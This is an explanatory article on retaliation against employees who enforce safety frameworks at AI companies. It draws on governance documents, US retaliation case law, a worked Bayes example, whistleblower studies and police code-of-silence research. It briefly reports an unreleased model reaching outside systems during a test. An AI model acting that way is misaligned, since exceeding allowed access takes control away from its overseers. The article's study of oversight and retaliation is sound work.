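# Retaliation against people who enforce safety rules inside AI companies

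## Who enforces safety rules inside an AI company

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published policies, usually called safety frameworks, on which tests and safeguards their models need before further training or release. Employees run the tests, hold back a release when the results are bad, investigate incidents and report breaches. This means checking the work of their colleagues, and often of their bosses. An internal enforcer is an employee whose job includes applying the company's safety rules to colleagues or superiors. Retaliation is harm done to an employee because they enforced a rule or reported a concern.

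Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. Twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, a meeting of governments and AI developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight among the frameworks' shared features. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that now rest partly on these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that in California a large developer that breaks its own framework now risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. What counts as a violation remains unclear, but the first person to notice one is likely to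 be someone who works at the company.

### Enforcers, whistleblowers, evaluators and critics

An enforcer mostly works inside the normal reporting chain, and delayed releases are an ordinary result of the job. A whistleblower takes a concern outside that chain, for instance to a regulator or a newspaper. The same person can be both, as when a tester writes to a regulator after her manager overrules her.

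Outside evaluators do similar technical work for a different employer. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models and safeguards, with a secure environment on site. These evaluators may work close to OpenAI's own testers, but if the relationship with OpenAI breaks down, their organisation can lose access while they keep their jobs.

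Any employee can be an internal critic, arguing against a decision without having a duty to apply a rule to it. An enforcer has that duty. Three invented cases illustrate the difference.

Suppose an engineer must certify that a model passed its cybersecurity tests, and she refuses to sign because she thinks the tests were too easy. She is an internal enforcer even if she is wrong about the tests.

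An employee's duties determine whether an objection counts as enforcement or criticism. For example, a policy executive might argue in meetings that a new product will harm teenagers and should not launch. This is enforcement if the company has made the executive responsible for the usage rules that the product must meet, but criticism if the executive's job is lobbying. The job title is not enough to tell which it is, and in a real dispute the company and the employee may well disagree about what the job was.

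If a researcher who trains models writes to the board of directors that the company's defences against theft are poor, this is closer to whistleblowing than to enforcing safety rules, even though the letter stays inside the company. Security is not the researcher's job, and the letter bypasses the managers. The classification changes if the board is a normal channel for complaints. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy to several people, at least one of whom must be a board member when the complaint concerns the officer in charge of the policy.

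Companies can retaliate against any of these people, but the enforcer differs mainly in facing that risk repeatedly. The engineer takes a risk at every release, though a smaller one than the researcher takes with a single letter, and she cannot avoid it by keeping quiet without failing at her job.

### The main posts and their powers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is in charge of the company's policy. The RSO approves development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments, reviews major contracts, monitors whether the policy has enough resources, receives reports of breaches and settles questions of interpretation. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers its models pose. The RSO and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether the report's assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans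 that follow from it.

Read literally, this lets the RSO block a decision by withholding consent. But the policy contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two, no reporting line for the RSO and no limit on who can remove the RSO. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board, receive the decision after it is made. Anthropic needs them to approve the report only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

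The RSO also now applies a less strict rule. As GovAI recounts, earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy promises a delay only in certain situations, for example when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors in highly capable models. Otherwise, the company weighs risks against benefits in each Risk Report. Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be right, but an RSO who could once point to a broken commitment now more often has to win an argument about whether the benefits justify the risks. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, was still listed as the latest on 2 December (Anthropic 2026).

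OpenAI gives the comparable work to a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, whose role is mostly advisory. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews test results and safeguards for each model that the framework covers, then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. The group makes the final decision only on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes all other final decisions and can do so without the group's participation. The framework says the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board can reverse Leadership's decisions.

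This text dates from April 2025 and appears to be the latest public version. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a phase of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version of the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing version to classify the company's new model.

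In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stronger check on training runs. A team would have to write a structured argument that a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, another team member would then write a dissent report on weaknesses in the argument, and the training team would have to answer it. The case would next go to a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run.

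On paper, this veto is a real power, and OpenAI was putting it into practice at the time. But it belongs to three executives, at least two of whom lead the research that a veto would hold up. The person who writes the dissent report can only make the objection hard to ignore. OpenAI described all of this as early guidelines and was still working on a framework to codify them.

The specialists who assess particular dangers rank below these reviewers. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) said that the head of safety, Saachi Jain, manages the research leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. The spokesperson was denying a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team.

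Google DeepMind divides safety enforcement among committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, review the company's plan for a model that approaches a dangerous level of ability. Council members are harder to single out for retaliation than one named officer, but their colleagues can outvote them. It is less clear from outside the company who can overrule a council.

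Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that it was often unclear who held the final decision or a veto. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25% each, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The study rated documents as they stood in 2025, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its score.

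Security staff and incident investigators have less prominent posts but more direct control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, describes response teams that establish the cause and extent of an incident and contain it where necessary. Access to an unreleased model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can require approval from several people. A security engineer can therefore refuse a colleague access as part of routine work, without involving a committee. The document does not specify whom the response teams report to, and for release decisions it refers to the *Preparedness Framework*, which puts the chief executive in charge.

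Investigators can also cause long delays. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. The agencies advise companies to preserve the evidence, shut the activity down, and verify containment before they resume, which means a research team has to wait while somebody does the verifying. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, so a researcher who loses a day's work to the pause has no particular person to blame.

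### Why the position is weak

People who enforce safety rules at AI companies get almost everything they need, starting with their jobs, from people whose work they can delay. Most of these companies have their headquarters in the United States, where employment is at will by default, which means an employer can dismiss a worker at any time without giving a reason, unless a contract or a law forbids the particular reason. An engineer who blocks a release can be dismissed within days without explanation. British law, which covers Google DeepMind's London staff, is stricter, since an employer needs a fair reason to dismiss someone after a qualifying period.

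Dismissal can cost an employee equity as well as salary. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, or in rights to shares, which vest (become the employee's own property) in instalments, commonly over four years. Someone who leaves early, by choice or otherwise, normally forfeits whatever has not vested. If a tester receives 4,800 shares that vest evenly over 48 months, and the company dismisses her after 18, she keeps 1,800 shares and loses 3,000. At $200 a share, she loses $600,000 on top of her salary. While a company is private, even vested shares can be difficult to sell without its cooperation.

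Stock market listings raise these stakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, noted in October that Anthropic had filed its S-1, the registration document for a US share offering, and TNW described OpenAI as preparing to list. An enforcer may have the most to lose near a listing, when a delay would also cost the company most. Colleagues can work out that the delay could lower the value of their shares too.

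Anthropic's policy bars any organisation that reviews its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company. The same rule covers the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their reporting chain. It does not cover the RSO or the staff who draft the reports, and it would be hard to extend it to them without changing how the company pays people. Still, if owning shares can bias an outsider's judgement, it can presumably bias an employee's, and an employee can also lose the shares for reaching a conclusion the company dislikes.

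Pressure through promotions and resources acts more slowly. A tester needs computing time, access to the model and help from the engineers who built it, and research teams want the same machines. At OpenAI, the leaders who decide on releases are also responsible for resourcing the framework. The September guidelines counter this pressure slightly by counting safety in the performance reviews of the senior leaders responsible for a training run. The guidelines may make those leaders more willing to listen, but they do not protect the person who reports a problem.

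Companies have reasons to design the post this way. A chief executive answers to the board for the whole company, and an employee with an unreviewable veto could make a very expensive mistake. TNW adds that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, while specialists who work beside the engineers may see more. Companies do sometimes pause. OpenAI did in August, and Anthropic halted the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pause, and an enforcer's job is harder when the chief executive wants to go ahead.

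Some rules will have to bind the chief executive. For AI that can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry control or monitor the use of models by insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO". An employee would have to operate those controls while depending on the CEO for their pay and position.

People who enforce safety rules face three pressures. Colleagues can freeze out someone who delays or reports their work. Powerful insiders can get unwritten exemptions from a rule for themselves or their projects, which makes an enforcer who applies the rule anyway look unreasonable. The company can also damage an enforcer's career by dismissing or demoting them, or by gradually reducing their access and influence.

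## What counts as retaliation

Whether a company retaliated depends on why it acted, and outsiders seldom have direct evidence of that. A company that dismisses or demotes an enforcer soon after she holds up a release may have an ordinary reason for doing so. American courts have dealt with this problem for decades, mostly in discrimination and fraud cases. The way they break it into parts is useful even when no statute covers the employee.

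### The four elements

An American employee who sues for retaliation generally has to prove four things: that she made a report the law protects, that her employer knew about it, that the employer took an adverse action against her (a harmful act such as dismissal or demotion), and that the report helped cause that action. She has to show that each is more likely than not to be true.

Trevor Murray's case against the Swiss bank UBS involved all four. Murray was a research strategist, and securities rules required him to certify that his reports to clients were independent and reflected his own views. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), two leaders of a trading desk pressed him to write reports that supported their strategies. He told his supervisor, who advised him not to alienate the desk. Although the supervisor had recently given Murray a strong performance review,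 he recommended removing him from the post. UBS dismissed Murray after the trading desk declined to take him. Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees of public companies who report fraud, and a jury awarded him $903,300. Murray was close to an internal enforcer because his job required him to uphold a rule against the wishes of colleagues.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of what an employee reasonably believes to be fraud or a breach of securities law. A complaint that a team skipped testing a model for biological weapons risks might not qualify. Punishing someone for such a complaint is still retaliation in the everyday sense, even if it breaks no law.

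It is harder to establish whether an employer knew of a report when several people take part in a decision. During deliberations, Murray's jurors asked the judge whether "UBS" meant the person with the final decision or anyone who contributed to it, even if only by not fighting for him. The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew of the report had affected the decision because of it. So if a vice-president at an AI company approves a list of thirty dismissals without having heard of a tester's complaint, the company may still have retaliated, provided that the manager who put the tester on the list knew of it.

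The Supreme Court set the usual threshold for harm in *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006). Sheila White mostly drove a forklift at a railway yard in Tennessee, where she was the only woman in her department. After she complained about her supervisor's remarks, the company suspended him for ten days, but it also took White off the forklift and gave her harder and dirtier track work. She complained twice to the federal agency that handles job discrimination, and days after the second complaint, a manager suspended her without pay for insubordination. The company later found, through its grievance procedure, that she had not been insubordinate, and it gave her back her job with pay for the 37 days she was suspended. A jury still awarded her $43,500 in damages, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

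The Court held that an action is serious enough if it might well have discouraged a reasonable worker from making or supporting a complaint. A supervisor's failure to invite an employee to lunch is a petty slight, but excluding her from a weekly training lunch that matters to her advancement could count. The Court also rejected the railway's argument that a change of duties within the same job description can never be retaliation. By this standard, an AI company may have taken an adverse action against a tester if it moves her from release decisions to writing documentation, even if her pay and title stay the same.

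Justice Alito agreed with the result but thought the test perverse. He argued that an employee who has suffered severe discrimination is harder to deter from complaining, so an employer could punish her more harshly before a court would call it retaliation. The majority replied that judges should look only at the punishment, not at the wrong that led to the complaint. Alito's objection seems relevant to AI safety, where a tester who believes a release could kill people might report it whatever the company did to her.

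White sued under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, which bans retaliation in general terms. Sarbanes-Oxley refers to discrimination in the "terms and conditions of employment", so it may be harder to sue under that law for harm outside work.

### Cause and the employer's defence

Under the but-for test, an employee must show that the employer would not have dismissed her if she had not made the report. The Supreme Court has required this of retaliation claims under Title VII since 2013. Sarbanes-Oxley has an easier test, which requires only that the report was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the dismissal.

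Even if an employee shows this, the employer can still defend itself by proving that it would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had made no report. It must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than "more likely than not."

Suppose a company dismisses an engineer partly because she missed deadlines and partly because she reported a skipped test, and nobody can work out whether it would have dismissed her for the deadlines alone. She loses under the but-for test, which requires her to prove that it would not have, but she wins under Sarbanes-Oxley because the burden of proof has shifted to the company. Cases this unclear are probably common, so the choice of legal test matters a good deal.

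Murray's case reached the Supreme Court over whether he also had to prove "retaliatory intent", which the Court took to mean something like animosity. In 2024 the justices unanimously decided that he did not. A manager who fires an employee without ill will, just to keep the traders happy, has still treated him worse because of his report. Justice Alito added in a separate opinion that an employee must still show an intent to discriminate, meaning an intent to treat him differently because of the report.

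UBS also objected to the trial judge telling the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss Murray. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three Second Circuit judges found this too loose and threw out the verdict. They said jurors might have ruled for Murray just because reports tend to get people fired, or because his report changed how UBS dismissed him without making dismissal more likely. They gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer before dismissing a whistleblower. Judge Pérez, dissenting, could not imagine a reasonable juror making either mistake. She thought "in any way" usefully covered indirect routes, such as moving someone to a job that the company is more likely to cut.

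Murray's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) counted eight federal circuits that use the looser definition the Second Circuit rejected. UBS's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) argued that this definition would make an employer liable even if a report had only delayed a dismissal. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025), so what counts as a contributing factor still depends on where the employee sues. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, used the looser definition in a 2019 railway case.

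The trial judge had called Murray's case "one of the closest" the court had seen, so a few words in the jury instructions could have changed the verdict. Almost fourteen years after UBS dismissed him, the jury verdict in his favor no longer stood.

### Discipline, redundancy and disagreement

The employer's defence, that it would have taken the same action without the complaint, is also a good working test outside court. If a company dismisses everyone who copies a model's weights to a personal drive, then dismissing a tester who does so is fair discipline, even if she has filed several complaints. If complaints made her immune, anyone in trouble would have a reason to file one.

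Redundancies are harder to judge, because a company can have a sincere reason for cutting jobs and still retaliate in choosing whose jobs to cut. If it closes 20 of 100 testing posts to save money, an outsider would want to know how managers ranked the 100 testers and whether they wrote the ranking down before a tester complained. If the company instead abolishes the one team that objected to a release, comparing members of that team can't show whether the company retaliated, since they all lost their posts. An outsider would have to compare the team with others of similar cost and usefulness.

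A manager who reads a tester's objection, disagrees and releases the model has not retaliated, even if the decision was a bad one, because overruling her does not punish her. Criticising her work is not necessarily retaliation either, since safety tests can be sloppy. But lowering her performance rating because she objected is retaliation. Fair criticism of enforcers can be very hard to tell from retaliation, because a review of their work has to cover how and when they object. A comment that a tester is "too rigid about minor risks" could be a fair assessment or a penalty for doing her job.

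### Signs of pretext

A pretext is a stated reason for an adverse action that is not the real one. Murray's jury did not have to find a pretext, because a true reason and a retaliatory reason can both contribute to a decision. But signs of pretext are often the best evidence outsiders can get of what caused the action.

People usually notice timing first. A manager at White's railway took her off the forklift in the same conversation in which he told her that her supervisor had been punished. The dates in Murray's case are easier to misread. He first reported the pressure in December 2011 and made a second report in January 2012. His supervisor suggested removing him two days before the second report, and UBS dismissed him less than four weeks after it. Someone who knew only about the second report would conclude that the plan to remove him came before he reported anything, and that UBS had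 not retaliated. Timing can also make an innocent company look guilty, for instance when an employee who expects to be dismissed files a complaint beforehand.

If an employer's reasons for acting against an employee change, or weren't written down at the time, that suggests someone made them up afterwards. But both can happen innocently. A personnel department may give a vague reason to spare the employee's feelings, then give the full one when she sues, and at-will employers have little need to record their reasons. A file of written warnings is weaker evidence of good faith if the first warning dates from the week after the complaint.

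White's manager suspended her the same afternoon, on a supervisor's word, and the grievance procedure later reached the opposite conclusion. Skipping a procedure removes the stage at which a false accusation would probably fail. But an AI company may have good grounds to cut off an employee's access within minutes if it suspects that she is leaking model weights, and hold the hearing later. Acting before a hearing is stronger evidence of retaliation if the company normally holds the hearing first and made an exception for her.

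The most persuasive sign of retaliation may be that other people committed the same breach and were punished less severely. Showing this requires finding people whose situations match, which is difficult from outside because companies keep disciplinary records confidential. Colleagues who seem to have gone unpunished may simply not have been caught, or may have received penalties that the dismissed employee never heard about.

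### When the enforcer did break the rule

Suppose a company forbids staff to keep test logs on personal laptops. Its security team knows of twelve people who broke this rule in the past year. It warned two and ignored the other ten. A tester then reports that a research team skipped a required test. Soon afterwards the company finds test logs on her personal laptop and dismisses her. She admits that she broke the rule.

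This case is harder than White's because the stated reason is true. But the breach alone does not explain the dismissal, because these figures show that such a breach usually leads to a warning at most. If the company would have given her just a warning had she not made the report, the report meets even the stricter but-for test. An event can have several but-for causes, and the breach and the report would both have been necessary here.

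The company might have a good answer. Her logs may have contained details of an unreleased model while the others' did not, or the company may have announced a crackdown before she complained. It could also argue that people who enforce rules must follow them more strictly than others. That position is reasonable if the company has applied it to other enforcers, or at least stated it in advance, but it looks more like an excuse if it first appears in the dismissal letter.

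How the company found the logs also matters. A routine scan of every laptop would have found them whether or not she had complained. If a manager ordered a search of her laptop alone the day after her report, the search was part of the retaliation, and what it found should count for little in the company's favor. White likewise alleged that her manager began monitoring her daily activities after she complained.

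On the facts first given, retaliation seems the more likely explanation. The example also shows how a rule that almost everyone breaks can endanger an enforcer, because it gives the company a factually true reason to dismiss nearly anyone who becomes inconvenient.

### How far timing should move an observer

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how much a dismissal soon after a complaint should count as evidence of retaliation. The figures in this example are invented.

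Suppose 300 employees lose their jobs within a year of making a safety complaint, and 60 of them (20%) would have kept their jobs if they had not complained. Employers who retaliate tend to act quickly, so half of these 60 dismissals come in the first month after the complaint. The other 240 are unrelated to the complaints and are spread evenly over the year, so 20 of them come in the first month. This means 30 of the 50 dismissals in the first month are retaliatory. An observer who knows only that a dismissal came within a month of the complaint should therefore put the chance of retaliation at 60% rather than 20%.

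In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how common the evidence is in retaliatory cases, divided by how common it is in the others. Here it is 50% divided by 8.3%, or about 6. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 4 by 6 gives odds of 6 to 4, which is a 60% probability of retaliation.

The ratio of 6 depends on innocent dismissals being spread evenly over time. If people often complain when they are already in trouble at work, more of the innocent dismissals will come soon after a complaint. If 60 of the 240 fall in the first month, the ratio drops to 2 and the observer should put the probability of retaliation at only 33%.

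For many enforcers, the timing of a dismissal doesn't help an observer judge whether it was retaliation. If a tester files a concern about some model every month, any dismissal, fair or unfair, will come within a month of a complaint. Because that timing is equally likely in both cases, it doesn't change the probability of retaliation.

| Invented case | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 40% |
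|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complaint, innocent dismissals spread evenly | 6 | 24% | 60% | 80% |
| People in trouble tend to complain | 2 | 10% | 33% | 57% |
| Enforcer who complains every month | 1 | 5% | 20% | 40% |

Other evidence can make up for weak timing. Suppose the observer finds that colleagues broke the same rule unpunished, and that this is four times as common in retaliatory cases as in others. The probability of retaliation then rises from 20% to 50% for the monthly complainer and from 60% to 86% for the one-time complainer. Multiplying ratios like this is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the true cause, and often they are not. A badly run company may skip procedures, write nothing down and punish people inconsistently without retaliating against anyone, so these three signs together should count for less than three independent ones.

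Someone judging a real case, such as one of the disputed OpenAI dismissals of 2026, would have to guess all these numbers. The starting figure greatly affects the result, so it would be better to take it from data.

### How often known whistleblowers suffer

Most of the available data concern whistleblowers rather than enforcers doing their daily work. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common.

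Of these 30 people, 17 suffered retaliation and three more may have, so the rate is between 57% and 67%, depending on the unclear cases. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and made little or no difference to 23–40%.

It helped the careers of the remaining 17–30%. Beri and Baker give the example of Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million from the settlement with the utility Pacific Gas and Electric and became a clean water activist. But Brockovich did not work for the utility, so her success gives employees little encouragement.

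Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light. In 45% of those cases, the employee stayed unnamed. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that the company had fired them, forced them to resign or significantly changed their duties. The percentages imply that these allegations come from about twenty cases at most.

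In a summary of the published version, Dyck and colleagues concluded that employees "seem to lose outright from whistleblowing". They made an exception for people who can sue on the government's behalf when a company defrauds it and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. In their sample, those who won such suits collected an average of $46.7 million. In healthcare, where these suits are more common, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere. The study found no evidence that the protections in Sarbanes-Oxley had an effect, but its data end only two years after the law passed.

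The two studies' figures, 60% and 82%, are the share of known whistleblowers who came to harm. Using either as the starting figure in the Bayes calculation would be a mistake, partly because the starting figure should be the share of post-complaint dismissals that were retaliatory.

The studies also don't show how often people who report a concern suffer retaliation for it. Beri and Baker point out that their sample contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded in reaching someone. Fame is a particular problem because retaliation makes a good news story, which helps make a case famous. In another invented example, suppose 1,000 employees report a concern and 50 of them, or 5%, suffer retaliation. Ten of those 50 cases become well known, but only five of the other 950 do. A researcher who studies only the 15 famous cases will find retaliation in 67% of them, more than thirteen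 times the true rate.

Other biases lead studies to understate retaliation. Samples miss people who stay silent because they expect retaliation and people who settle in secret. Dyck and colleagues note that the whistleblowers they studied had weighed the consequences and chosen to proceed, so the sample probably understates the harm a typical employee would face for whistleblowing. These data don't show which bias is larger.

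A usable base rate of retaliation would need a count of every internal safety complaint, including those a manager settled the same week, and a record of what happened afterwards to each person who complained. AI companies hold most of that information.

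## Peer pressure and the code of silence

A person who enforces safety rules at an AI company depends on her colleagues as well as her managers. Her colleagues run the experiments she has to check, and they are usually the first to know when somebody has skipped a step. If they punish anyone who reports a coworker, she stops hearing about breaches. They may also treat her as an informer, since reporting breaches is her job.

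Most research on peer pressure and the code of silence concerns the police. Officers often work out of their supervisors' sight, and a colleague may be the only witness a court or police chief would believe.

### How a code differs from loyalty, fear and doubt

A code of silence is a group norm against reporting colleagues, which the group enforces by punishing members who do. People also keep quiet for other reasons. Suppose an engineer notices that a colleague has recorded a safety test as passed, although it seems nobody ran it, and she tells no one. She may be loyal to him and not want him to lose his job. If his manager ordered the shortcut, she may fear punishment from the manager rather than from the group. Or she may doubt that he did anything wrong, because the logs could be stored somewhere she can't see.

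An employee who sees a colleague break a safety rule is keeping to a code of silence if the only thing stopping her from reporting him is how the rest of the team would treat her afterwards. They might stop answering her messages or leave her out of the next project.

Her reason for not reporting him determines what would change her mind. If she honestly doubts what happened, finding the complete logs would settle it. A guarantee that nobody would ever learn who reported him would remove the pressure of the code of silence and her fear of the manager. It wouldn't change her mind if she is acting out of loyalty, because he would still lose his job.

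Outsiders usually can't tell why colleagues stay silent. *Black sheep and walls of silence* (Muehlheusser and Roider, 2008) describes a German case from July 2003, in which a DaimlerChrysler test driver allegedly tailgated a slower car at about 150 miles per hour. Its driver lost control and hit two trees, and she and her two-year-old daughter died. The court needed to know when the test driver left headquarters and when he reached the test site, but his colleagues claimed they could not remember any details. Two other motorists gave the evidence that convicted him. The judge later complained about the colleagues and presumed that none of them wanted to look like an informer. That is plausible, but loyalty to the driver or fear of the employer would have produced the same testimony.

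### What police officers report

The best American survey on the subject is more than 25 years old. For *Police Attitudes Toward Abuse of Authority* (Weisburd, Greenspan and colleagues, 2000), interviewers telephoned a random sample of officers from departments with at least ten full-time staff. Of the 121 departments selected, 113 took part, and 925 officers completed the interview. The overall response rate was 81.5%, which is high for a survey on such a sensitive subject.

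About 83% of the officers disagreed that a code of silence is an essential part of the trust that good policing needs. But 67.4% agreed that an officer who reports a colleague's misconduct is likely to get the cold shoulder from other officers, and 52.4% agreed that it is not unusual for officers to turn a blind eye to improper conduct. Sixty-one percent disagreed that police always report serious crimes that involve abuse of authority.

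If 83% of officers reject the code and 67% expect colleagues to punish people who break it, at least half must do both. So a code of silence can persist in a department where most officers privately dislike it, as long as each expects the others to enforce it. Muehlheusser and Roider cite surveys from the Netherlands, Sweden and Croatia that fit this pattern. Most officers surveyed disapproved of certain misconduct and thought it should be reported, but were quite unsure whether their colleagues would report it.

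Weisburd and colleagues measured what officers expect, which may differ from what happens to those who report. A cold shoulder is also a fairly mild penalty, and only a quarter of the officers surveyed thought whistleblowing was not worth it.

*Police Code of Silence Facts Revealed* (Trautman, 2000) reports higher figures. In its survey, 79% of respondents knew of a code of silence, and 46% said they had witnessed misconduct and concealed it. The most common reason they gave for not reporting was fear that colleagues would ostracise or blackball them. Trautman's institute approached 3,714 officers and recruits, but one part of the project set out to find officers who had taken part in the code. Weisburd's random sample is therefore a better guide to how common silence is, though the reasons Trautman's respondents gave are still informative.

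In *The Measurement of Police Integrity*, Klockars, Ivkovich and colleagues (2000) gave 3,235 officers in 30 agencies 11 short invented cases instead of asking about real misconduct. In one case, an officer takes a watch from a burgled jewellery shop. Officers said how serious each case was, what punishment would and should follow, and whether they and their colleagues would report it, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. The agencies were not a representative sample. Most were municipal forces, too many were in the Northeast and none were in the West, and some agencies refused to take part.

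Most officers said they would report theft, bribery or the beating of a suspect who was already under control. Most would not report free meals, holiday gifts or an off-duty security business, which many didn't regard as wrong. Most also would not report an officer who finds a drunk colleague's car in a ditch and drives him home instead of reporting the accident. Officers expected the penalty for this cover-up to be suspension without pay, so they knew their agencies took it seriously. It is the only one of the 11 cases in which the misconduct is protecting another officer.

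In ten of the 11 cases, officers rated themselves as more willing to report than their colleagues. They may have overrated themselves or underestimated their colleagues. If they underestimated their colleagues, just publishing the survey's results inside the agency could weaken the code of silence.

Klockars and colleagues compared two large city police forces in detail. Agency 2 had a national reputation for integrity, and a local newspaper had once called Agency 23 the most corrupt police department in the country. Their officers' own answers on four of the cases were as follows.

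| Case | Seriousness, Agency 2 | Seriousness, Agency 23 | Would report, Agency 2 | Would report, Agency 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a watch from a crime scene | 4.97 | 4.79 | 4.92 | 3.36 |
| Takes a bribe from a speeding driver | 4.94 | 4.78 | 4.67 | 3.02 |
| Keeps the money from a found wallet | 4.94 | 4.55 | 4.74 | 2.95 |
| Punches a suspect already under control | 4.45 | 3.49 | 4.02 | 2.53 |

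Officers in the two forces mostly agreed that theft and bribery are very serious, but they differed far more over whether they would report them. In Agency 23 there was no case that a majority of officers would report, while in Agency 2 a majority would report seven of the 11 cases. This is good evidence that officers stay silent about theft for reasons other than thinking it acceptable, and that police work does not inevitably produce a strong code of silence.

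Fear of colleagues may not explain the whole gap. Officers in Agency 2 expected dismissal in the four most serious cases, whereas those in Agency 23 expected it only for the theft of the watch. An officer who thinks management will let the offender off lightly has less reason to report him, even if nobody would hold the report against her.

More recent work suggests that a group can enforce a code long before anyone commits a crime. Durrant (2024), in *Is banter bullying or a necessary part of the police officer toolkit*, interviewed three teams of British police officers and staff. The teams used banter partly to find out who was suited to the job. Colleagues and supervisors saw objecting to it as a sign that someone was unsuited, and those who objected could be ostracised. A recruit who learns that she could be ostracised for objecting to a joke will probably expect worse if she objects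 to something serious.

However, Aronie and Lopez, in *Keeping Each Other Safe*, cite a representative 2017 survey of more than 8,000 American police officers, in which 84% said that officers should be required to intervene when they believe a colleague is about to use unnecessary force. Intervening is easier to reconcile with loyalty than reporting is, because it can save the colleague from punishment as well as the suspect from harm. An AI tester who warns a team before it skips a test may likewise meet less resentment than one who reports the skipped test a week later.

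Police forces also have internal enforcers, the officers who investigate other officers. *Police who investigate Police* (Loves, 2015) examines the stigma, or "occupational taint", that comes with this work. It also discusses the opposite concern, that investigators who come from the police keep the loyalties they learned there. An investigator who wants her old colleagues to accept her again has a reason to go easy on them. A company that staffs its safety team from its research teams gives the safety team the same reason to be lenient.

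### Whether misconduct spreads

Misconduct may spread among colleagues who tolerate it. The economists Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart tested this in 2019 with four years of records on about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police. Because people who break rules may simply seek each other's company, the economists tried to isolate peer influence by looking at what happened when officers moved between working groups. According to PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion*, a 10% increase in the proportion of an officer's peers with a history of alleged misconduct raised the officer's own chance of misconduct over the next three months by nearly 8%. When the number of such peers fell, the remaining officers behaved better.

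Simpson and Kirk, in *Is police misconduct contagious?*, found no association between a Dallas police officer's risk of misconduct and the past disciplinary records of the officers she happened to work with on calls. They used more than 1.1 million emergency calls from 2013 and 2014 to work out which of 3,475 officers had attended incidents together. An officer's own record and the neighbourhood she patrolled were better predictors of her risk.

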